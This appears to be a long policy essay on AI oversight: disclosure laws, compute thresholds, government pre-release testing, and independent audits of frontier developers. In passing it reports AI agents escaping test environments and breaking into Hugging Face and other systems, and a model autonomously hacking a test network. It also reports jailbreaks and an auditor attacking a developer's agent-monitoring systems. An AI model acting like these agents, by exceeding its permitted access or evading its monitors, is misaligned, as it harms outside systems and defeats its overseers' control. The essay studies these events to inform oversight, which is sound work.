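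Half of each report would cover the model's capabilities. The developer would describe the model's intended uses and expected benchmark scores, then list every evaluation it had run, with the results, who did the testing and on what scale. These evaluations would include tests for help with cyberattacks, help with weapon design, and the model's ability to copy itself. The other half would cover computation: the total number of operations, the training time, the number and type of chips, how they were connected, where they were and who owned them. Developers need most of these computation figures for their own budgets, so reporting them would take little extra work.

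A developer would send the first version of its report before training began, update it during training, complete it before release and add to it afterwards. Ideally, the government would have at least a month's notice before training and again before release. The reports would go to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a small government unit, where a policy manager and two technical experts would read them and advise other departments.

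Mulani and Whittlestone argued that the government would still need reports from developers, even though three had just promised the UK early access to their models. The reports could include results of tests that the government lacked the expertise to run, and facts that nobody can learn by using a model, such as the amount of computation used to train it. They could also arrive before there was a finished model to test.

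The proposal identifies two main dangers. Details might leak to a rival or a criminal, so only a few trusted officials would see the full reports. The more serious danger is that reporting could discourage companies from testing. To counter this, the proposal suggests that the government promise to use the information only in certain ways, and perhaps protect companies from liability. The scheme would be voluntary, partly because compulsory or duplicate requests might lower the quality of the answers.

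That last argument is partly convincing, because a legal department answering a compulsory request will tend to disclose the minimum. But a voluntary scheme cannot make a developer take part, and three officials could have done little to check what the other developers sent. Still, the scheme was well designed for getting evidence by a fixed date. If it had started that summer, the Office could have gone to Bletchley with test results for any large model due for release that autumn.

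### The American order of 2023

Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made such reports compulsory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the model's weights and any red-teaming results.

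The order gave the department 90 days to begin requiring reports, so none could have reached the ministers at Bletchley. The reports also went only to the US government. Because the duty to report rested on an executive order, it ended when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### What the law now requires

Statutes in the European Union, California and New York now oblige developers to disclose information. The table compares their main terms.

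| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Company size | No minimum | Fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main recipient | European Commission's AI Office | The public, and a state emergency office | The public, and a new state oversight office |
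| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act applies to all providers of general-purpose models, its term for foundation models, and adds duties for those whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them and reduce the risks they find, and the Commission can test the models itself. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Providers that sign it send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each new model. Signing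 is optional, but providers that don't sign must show that they comply in another way.

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework on their websites and follow it. Frontier developers of any size must publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internally used models, which the public may never see.

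New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the act close to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, they cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, so a first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. They also removed a provision that would have let the state's attorney general read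 each developer's safety protocol without redactions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out the final act's requirements. A large developer's framework must describe, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and how it manages risks from its internal use of models. Before release, a developer must publish a report with the model's intended uses, a summary of its risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement in them. The system cards that many developers already publish meet this requirement if they contain this information. A developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, provided it justifies the redaction and keeps a record.

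Every three months, large developers will also send the new office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The first summaries should arrive in the spring of 2027, shortly before the Geneva summit. The office may share them with other government agencies, but its first public report, with anonymised incident data, is not due until January 2028. Swiss officials will therefore get little from the office before the summit unless New York decides to help them.

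The law also defines risk narrowly. A catastrophe is a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Kamala Harris's example of an algorithm that drops a pensioner from a health plan falls far outside this definition, as do most harms that build slowly.

Both state laws face opposition from Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. A legal briefing on Mondaq warned that the RAISE Act could meet federal opposition as a result, and Wiley Rein says the final law is in tension with the administration's push for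 a single federal statute. An executive order cannot override a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling. But a government that plans to rely on Californian or New York disclosures has to allow for the chance that they will stop.

### Compute thresholds

All of these rules use training compute to decide which models they cover. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that computers carry out to train a model. For a language model's initial training, a common approximation is

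C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 200 billion parameters per token and learns from 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just above the EU's threshold and only 12% of California's.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the basic case for this approach. Developers have made models more capable by training them with more computation, and many of the new capabilities have harmful uses as well as good ones. Compute is also convenient for regulators because developers can estimate it before training starts, there are accepted ways to measure it, and data-centre operators might be able to confirm it. But the paper also says regulators should update their thresholds and combine them with other measures.

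Until recently, the main worry was that fixed compute thresholds would catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, also concluded that regulators would have to raise a compute threshold over time or handle a large number of models.

Anthropic has now shown that a threshold can also miss models at the frontier. Its chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) on 4 December 2026. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that this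 figure includes the later stages of training, so the models do not fall below the threshold because those stages were left out. Anthropic did not say which models it meant, and one reply in the forum guessed that the largest, such as Fable, took more than that.

If that guess is right, California's law still covers Anthropic, because training one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. Anthropic would still need a framework. But the law requires a developer to publish a report before release only for models above the threshold, so Anthropic could legally release a record-setting model below 10²⁶ operations without a report. A company whose models all fell below the threshold would have no duties under the law.

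Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew a similar conclusion. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites him as saying that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The recommendation is more credible because it would add to Anthropic's own duties.

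The episode also weakens the claim that outsiders can check compute. Outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute figures, and developers usually keep these numbers secret from competitors. A regulator using a compute threshold therefore mostly has to take a developer's word on whether the law applies to a model.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the EU's level, would help for a while. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations with one twenty-seventh as many, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below the lowered threshold. Meanwhile, companies with more chips would keep training ordinary models above it. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many harmless models while missing some dangerous ones.

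### Size, capability and reach as alternatives

California Governor Gavin Newsom asked for expert advice on such questions in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of threshold: the developer's size, the cost of training (including compute), the model's capabilities, and the model's effect on the world, such as its number of users.

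The report advises against using ordinary measures of company size to decide which developers are covered. DeepSeek was a small company when it produced a model that influenced the whole industry, while a large bank that experiments with AI might qualify on headcount alone. California and New York still chose revenue, combined with compute, to spare start-ups the cost of writing a framework. As a result, a small company with a very dangerous model has to publish a transparency report but not a framework.

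Capability is closest to what governments care about. To stop models from helping with cyberattacks, for example, a law could cover any model that scores above a certain level on a cyber evaluation. But a developer knows the score only after training, too late for any duty that concerns the training itself. People also disagree about which evaluations to trust. And a developer would have to run good tests to learn whether it must disclose its test results, so a company that tests badly might escape the duty. A threshold based on the number of users has a similar problem, because nobody knows the number until after release, and the developer of a freely downloadable model may never know it.

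Capability is still worth measuring directly, as Anthropic's data show. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Most of the difference came from later training. Kaplan was replying to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers agree on limits based partly on first-stage performance. Anthropic prefers to combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much of the research is done by AI. It also favors letting independent evaluators see its internal processes.

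Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be used alone and works best as an easily applied first filter for choosing which models to examine closely. The EU's law comes closest to this approach. It sets a compute threshold, but the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or its reach, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses. This seems the most sensible design so far, although it needs officials who can tell which models deserve a closer look.

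### The risk of box-ticking

Some scholars call this publishing "transparency washing" because they think companies produce documents and governments collect them without anyone behaving differently. The California report acknowledges that disclosure without independent checks is not enough. It describes how tobacco and oil companies knew from their own research that their products did harm but told the public otherwise.

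It replies that disclosure works better in public, where journalists, academics and campaigners can examine what companies publish, as well as officials. It also recommends that governments set clear standards for the documents and decide in advance how they will analyse them and which decisions will depend on them. Companies already hold much of the information, so the cost of sharing it should be modest. American constitutional law favours requirements to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information over requirements to disclose subjective information, which is another reason to ask for test results and compute figures before asking for a company's opinion of its own safety.

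The evidence so far supports parts of both positions. Because the frameworks were public, Stelling and colleagues could compare twelve companies and notice that xAI had dropped its thresholds, as the reply predicts. But the penalties in the American laws may encourage vague frameworks. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a framework that promises little is legally safest. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

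This already seems to be happening to some extent at Anthropic. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework". The SaferAI researchers chose to score Anthropic's older, voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. A company can evidently make fewer commitments in the document that the law enforces than in a voluntary one it can revise as it likes.

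Voluntary disclosure can also go beyond what the laws require. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures are directly relevant to the fear that AI development will outrun human control. But Anthropic chose the measures, took the measurements and decided when to publish them, and no rival has to produce comparable ones.

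## Government testing of models before release

A government that tests a model itself does not have to accept the developer's choice of what to measure. But it still needs access to the model, so officials have to persuade or compel the company to provide it. The UK and the US rely mainly on persuasion. The European Commission has had legal powers since August 2026 and, according to press reports, was preparing in December to use them on two developers.

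### How a state testing body works

The two best-known testing bodies are the UK's AISI and CAISSI, a centre in the US Commerce Department that began as the US AI Safety Institute and was then called CAISI. Both need developers' consent, so before a test the two sides negotiate which version of the model the testers will get and for how long, who will see the results, and what the testers may publish. The developer then usually gives the testers a private connection to a model running on its own computers, so that the weights never leave its control.

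The testers run their own tasks, preferably ones the developer has never seen and so cannot have trained the model on. They report to the developer first so it can fix a flaw before the public can exploit it, as OpenAI did with the jailbreak AISI found in GPT-5.5. If the testers publish their findings, they do so later and leave out details that would help attackers.

Neither AISI nor CAISI has the legal power to stop a release, so a developer that receives an alarming report can still launch on schedule. The report may still be useful, because a ministry that knows a model's capabilities can warn hospitals and power companies before attackers get hold of the model.

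### Depths of access

What testers can find depends on how much the developer lets them see.

| Access | What testers can do | What they can find | What they will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send prompts to the product with its filters on | Whether an ordinary user can get past the safeguards | What the model could do without the safeguards |
| Model without safeguards | Run the same tasks with refusals and filters off | Something close to the model's full capability | How well the released product resists misuse |
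| Internal data and staff | Read logs and internal test results, and question the people who did the work | Failures during development, and risks from the company's own use of the model | Anything the company did not record |

When a model declines to write a program that breaks into a hospital's network, a tester who uses only the public interface cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or has the skill but was trained to refuse. Testing the model without safeguards largely settles the question, and also indicates what a criminal could do after stealing the weights or finding a reliable jailbreak. But the result overstates what an ordinary customer can do, so a government also needs to know how hard the safeguards are to defeat. The six hours that AISI's experts spent on GPT-5.5 give a rough idea of that difficulty.

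Internal access matters most for harm that occurs before release. A government tester who received a finished model a month before its launch would not have learned of the evaluation in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, unless OpenAI disclosed it. Internal access can also give testers the records of real use they need to build realistic tests. These records are full of trade secrets, so companies are reluctant to share them.

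### What AISI has found

The British arrangement started in mid-2023, when three developers promised early access to their models. At the Bletchley summit that November, developers and governments agreed on testing before release.

In May 2024, days after the Seoul summit, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for the pre-release tests that were supposed to be a focus of its work, according to Rowe's summary in *MPs on AI*. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused and to publish its reasons for refusing, according to a copy of their press release on Wired-Gov. Computer Weekly noted that they were relying on reports by the news outlet Politico and had not themselves investigated which company had refused what. Naming the companies would have been an easy way to put pressure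 on them, though AISI might have hesitated to embarrass developers whose next models it wanted to test.

Access improved after that. By September 2026, AISI had typically tested models before their public release, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Bloomberg reported that AISI had also become the best-funded government body doing this work.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test models' hacking ability. In many cyber evaluations, testers plant a flaw for the model to find. AISI's testers planted none in Zero Energy and reviewed the network's design for security, as a careful company would, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A model could get in only by finding a weakness the designers had not intended.

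OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. From these 12 attempts, AISI could be 95% confident only that the model gets into this network at least 78% of the time, because a model with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

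That figure applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards off, so the result does not describe the public version. No security team was watching the network, whereas a real company might notice an intruder within five hours. Thesis9 also reports that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. These caveats seriously limit what the test can predict about a particular company, but they don't change the main finding that a model can find its own way through a network whose designers tried to secure it.

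AISI published the result on 1 December, within weeks of the model's release. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. An institute that already has staff, a test network and an agreement with the developer can evidently produce evidence fast enough for a summit, but the UK took about three years to put all of these in place.

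### The American order of June 2026

President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report their own test results. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the government asks developers for the models themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order therefore puts security agencies in charge and gives the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role.

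The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a testing scheme. They had to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and choose the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with three elements:

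- A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
- It can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
- It can work with them to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to its trusted partners, which may be before the public gets it. If the partners get the model two weeks before the public, officials could have it for up to 44 days before its public release. That is much longer than the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Developers can stay out of the scheme, and those that take part can release a model even if it does badly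 in the tests.

This threshold measures only hacking ability. Unlike a compute threshold, it can catch a model that reached the frontier with relatively little computation, but it would miss one that could help someone grow a dangerous virus unless that model was also good at hacking. Outsiders cannot tell where the threshold lies or whether officials apply it evenly.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and past projects in AI and cybersecurity, and they don't take money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make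 the final decision. The article also calls for published criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none. An extra assessor would take up some of the 30 days, but the article considers this manageable.

Officials completed the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, when Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported growing unease about the secrecy. A further order and an accord with the industry followed on 29 September. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI's staff were answering to the White House. Other governments will find it harder to rely on the staff's results under this arrangement, because the White House also wants American companies to stay ahead, though the staff may do their work just as well. The difficulty will be greater if those governments cannot read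 the testing methods.

The think tank Third Way argues that tests should be compulsory, because developers can withdraw from a voluntary scheme at any time. It also doubts that CAISSI has the money to assess models systematically. Its main example is from 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, when the government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 and in effect suspended access to it worldwide. Anthropic had launched the model three days earlier. Another company had found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had played no part in the earlier safety evaluations. According to Third Way, no systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 riskier than other models.

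The US government evidently could take a model off the market, even though its testing scheme ruled out licensing, and it used that power separately from the scheme. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, presents the order and the directive as signs that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics and into national security. This is bad for a government that wants evidence about risk, because a company that fears a sudden ban has a reason to keep quiet about the next jailbreak.

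A legal duty to undergo tests would also have limits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, examined a proposed federal framework that would require models to undergo evaluation by CAISSI before release. CAISSI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISSI missed its deadline. The duty would therefore ensure a completed test before release only if CAISSI had the capacity to finish in time. On 22 September, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them. If a thorough test takes one team three weeks and the deadline is 30 days, a centre with one team would finish testing only one of the three in time.

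### How Britain lost access and regained it

The American scheme soon affected the British one. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of US organisations without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, says this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Ruberry reported that people in Britain began to fear that only the US government would review frontier models.

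On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the government made the request because it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and because the developers were American companies. Kelly reported that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September.

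The White House reversed its position within three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report from 11 October that developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed that the tests would continue and credited close work with the US and a recent summit hosted by King Charles. When Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

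AISI lost access for several weeks because a third party, which had signed no agreement with the institute, asked the developers to withhold it. AISI had not broken any agreement, and the UK had not passed any law that anyone might have objected to. If the same thing happened in May 2027, British ministers would go to Geneva with no evidence of their own about the newest models.

### What the European Commission can demand

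The EU relies on law instead, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can first request documents from a developer. If these do not show whether the developer complies, or if there is reason to suspect a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it.

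The Act's fines also apply to a developer that refuses access. The maximum is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for a first violation in California or New York. A small developer with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined €15 million.

These powers are much stronger than AISI's, but they do not amount to a test before release, because the Act does not make developers wait for the Commission's approval. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exemption could soon affect enforcement. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments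 and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the exemption covered such tests.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds similar limits in the Act's duty to report incidents. It argues for interpreting the rules on models in light of their purpose, so that events like the Hugging Face break-in do not go unreported. The Commission might succeed with a similar argument about its power to investigate. If that argument fails, the Commission will be able to use Europe's strongest lever only once a model is on sale. AISI, which has no legal powers, will continue to see some models earlier.

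### The British argument over a law

British MPs had begun to raise the question before the September dispute became public. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face break-in. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) discussed testing by regulators before AI systems reach the market, in a chapter on problems with existing protections. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions the committee might ask the companies, including whether the law should require safety tests before release.

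That committee published its findings on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework:

1. No definition of acceptable harm or of risk thresholds
2. No statutory power to obtain access to models
3. No independent verification of developers' safety claims
4. Too little control over training, containment and the internal use of models before release
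5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. No compulsory incident reporting
7. No power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights
9. Inadequate rules on liability and redress
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers

The MPs praised AISI's work, but pointed out that it is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation guarantees very little. A developer can withhold a model, keep quiet about an incident, or release a model that AISI considers dangerous if its own assessment is more favourable. In the committee's view, the government should decide which risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for those decisions. The committee wants access by law because a government cannot do this if it sees only the models that companies choose to show it.

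Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, replied on BBC television on 6 December. Independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, he said, and no single country could pass such a law on its own. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, and Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) both report his remarks. His argument seems to run like this:

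1. Companies in the US and China build most frontier models, so the UK has little power over them.
2. If the UK alone required independent tests before release, some of these companies might keep their models out of the country.
3. Losing the models would do the UK more harm than continuing without a law.
4. The UK should therefore not pass such a law by itself.

**The UK's power over foreign developers.** The committee agrees with Reynolds about where the companies are, but Liam Byrne, its chair, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU's law takes this approach, applying to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. This gives a government no access to a model that nobody offers in its country. Anthropic initially made Mythos 5.1 available only to American organisations, so a right to test models before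 their sale in Britain would not have given the UK government access to it. Such a right would also do little about Chinese models whose weights anyone can download from a server abroad.

**Whether developers would leave.** The EU has introduced similar rules, and so far the leading American developers have mostly stayed. In its blueprint for a US federal framework, OpenAI cites American companies' signing of the EU's code of practice as an example of international coordination. Meta refused to sign the code, but the EU's AI Act binds it anyway. Some evidence does support Reynolds. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-processing Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable European regulation, although the dispute was largely about data protection.

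The European experience shows that an AI law does not necessarily cost a country its access to frontier models. It is weaker evidence about the law Reynolds was discussing. The EU has around 450 million people and the UK fewer than 70 million, so a company gives up much less by leaving Britain. The EU's Act also requires less than a compulsory government test before every release would, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. Developers' reaction to the first large fine will be better evidence than their willingness to sign a code.

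Reynolds's comparison assumes that the UK keeps its access to models without a law. Washington's interruption of AISI's access in September is strong evidence against this, because the UK was then doing exactly what Reynolds recommends. But a British law might have made that dispute harder to settle. Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced a legal duty to give AISI their models and a White House request not to. Both companies have far more to lose in the US, and the easiest way to satisfy both governments would have been to delay the models' release in Britain.

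Constantin, citing the Guardian, reports that British officials worry AISI could lose early access to American models if a new regulator is created. This seems plausible, because a company will show an unfinished model more readily to researchers who can only give advice than to a body that can impose fines. The government could keep AISI separate from the regulator, but developers would still ask whether the regulator could see AISI's results.

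Reynolds has a good case about what the UK would lose if developers withdrew their best models. Narayan said in October that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots. British defenders would lose tools like these, but attackers in other countries could still use the models against British hospitals, so refusing to admit an untested model would not protect the UK from it. The committee would presumably answer that trust matters too, because it believes people and businesses will not adopt AI widely without it. Neither side has estimated the size of either loss.

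Reynolds's reply is therefore a fairly strong argument against a law that would hold back every new model until a British body had tested it. It is a much weaker argument against a law like the EU's, under which officials could demand documents and access from companies already selling in the country, without delaying any release. Such a law would fill part of the second gap on the committee's list, but the UK would still depend on goodwill in California and Washington for tests before release.

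Constantin notes that the head of MI6, the UK's foreign intelligence service, had called that same week for testing before release to become the norm. The committee is collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes the UK can help secure during its G20 presidency in 2027. A convention would meet Reynolds's objection to acting alone, but it would have to overcome the opposition to global governance that the US declared in New Delhi.

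## Independent audits, insurance and liability

Independent auditors check whether an AI company's safety claims are true and whether its staff follow its policies, whereas government testers such as AISI examine the company's models. British MPs listed the lack of such audits as one of the ten gaps in the UK's framework. Private organisations have begun to do them on a small scale.

### How an audit runs

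In March 2026, a researcher from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researcher found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, meaning that an outsider worked with roughly an employee's access. A capability evaluation, which tests the model itself, would have missed these weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

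Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe what a full audit should involve. In outline, it has five steps.

1. The auditor and the developer agree on the scope. It may be a single claim, such as that the company's monitors catch agents trying to leave a test environment, or the company's safety and security as a whole.
2. The developer opens its models, training records, minutes of safety decisions and staff to the auditor. A few auditors may have to read the most sensitive papers on site.
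3. The auditor gathers evidence, using its own measures where possible, and compares it with the company's policies, the law and good practice in the industry.
4. The developer may correct factual errors in the draft, but it may not influence the conclusions.
5. The auditor reports its conclusions, its reasoning and how much confidence they deserve. The company's board gets the full report and the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

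The result of a one-off model test stays true of the model version tested, but an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days if, for example, the company gives its agents new permissions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw the finding when those conditions change. They propose periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after a major release or incident and automated checks in between.

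Practice is still far from this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the research groups METR and Redwood Research carried out the only outside investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

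### Levels of assurance, and why private auditors

Audits described as "independent" can vary widely in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on trust and assess risks across the company. Audits at levels 3 and 4 are not yet possible. They would rely even less on trust, and at level 4 auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

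The proposal recommends level 1 for every developer whose models are at most a year behind the best, and level 2 soon for the leading developers. A minister who hears that auditors have approved a model could then ask which level the audit met, because at level 1 the company may still have hidden something.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, commercial or non-profit, to direct government audits because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise, staff and speed. They also don't trust companies to audit themselves, which has gone badly in other industries. To keep the private auditors honest, an accreditation programme would certify them under public rules, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" could revoke their accreditation. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US. The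 government would have the final say over the new body's standards.

Events since January have strengthened the case in one respect. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic throughout the weeks in September and October when AISI had lost its early access to American models, so in that instance a private auditor with a contract was less exposed to a dispute between governments. But several of the people who wrote the proposal work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would get some of the new work. A private auditor also has no more power than AISI to enter a company that refuses access.

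People who can do this work are also scarce. METR's second project at Anthropic, on how far AI is speeding up the company's research, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, asking the same question at six companies would take more than three person-years.

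### What access, data and computing power buy

Auditors ask for more access to models, and developers resist, partly to protect trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They simulated the auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, and trained it on three tasks while varying its access, data and computing power.

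- **Access** began with the model's output alone, then added its raw scores, then its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), working inward from the output.
- **Data** was the number of queries the auditor could send.
- **Compute** was the size of the probe, in parameters.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and compute |
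| Detect a developer that passes off the response to one input as the response to another | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access, above all to early hidden layers |
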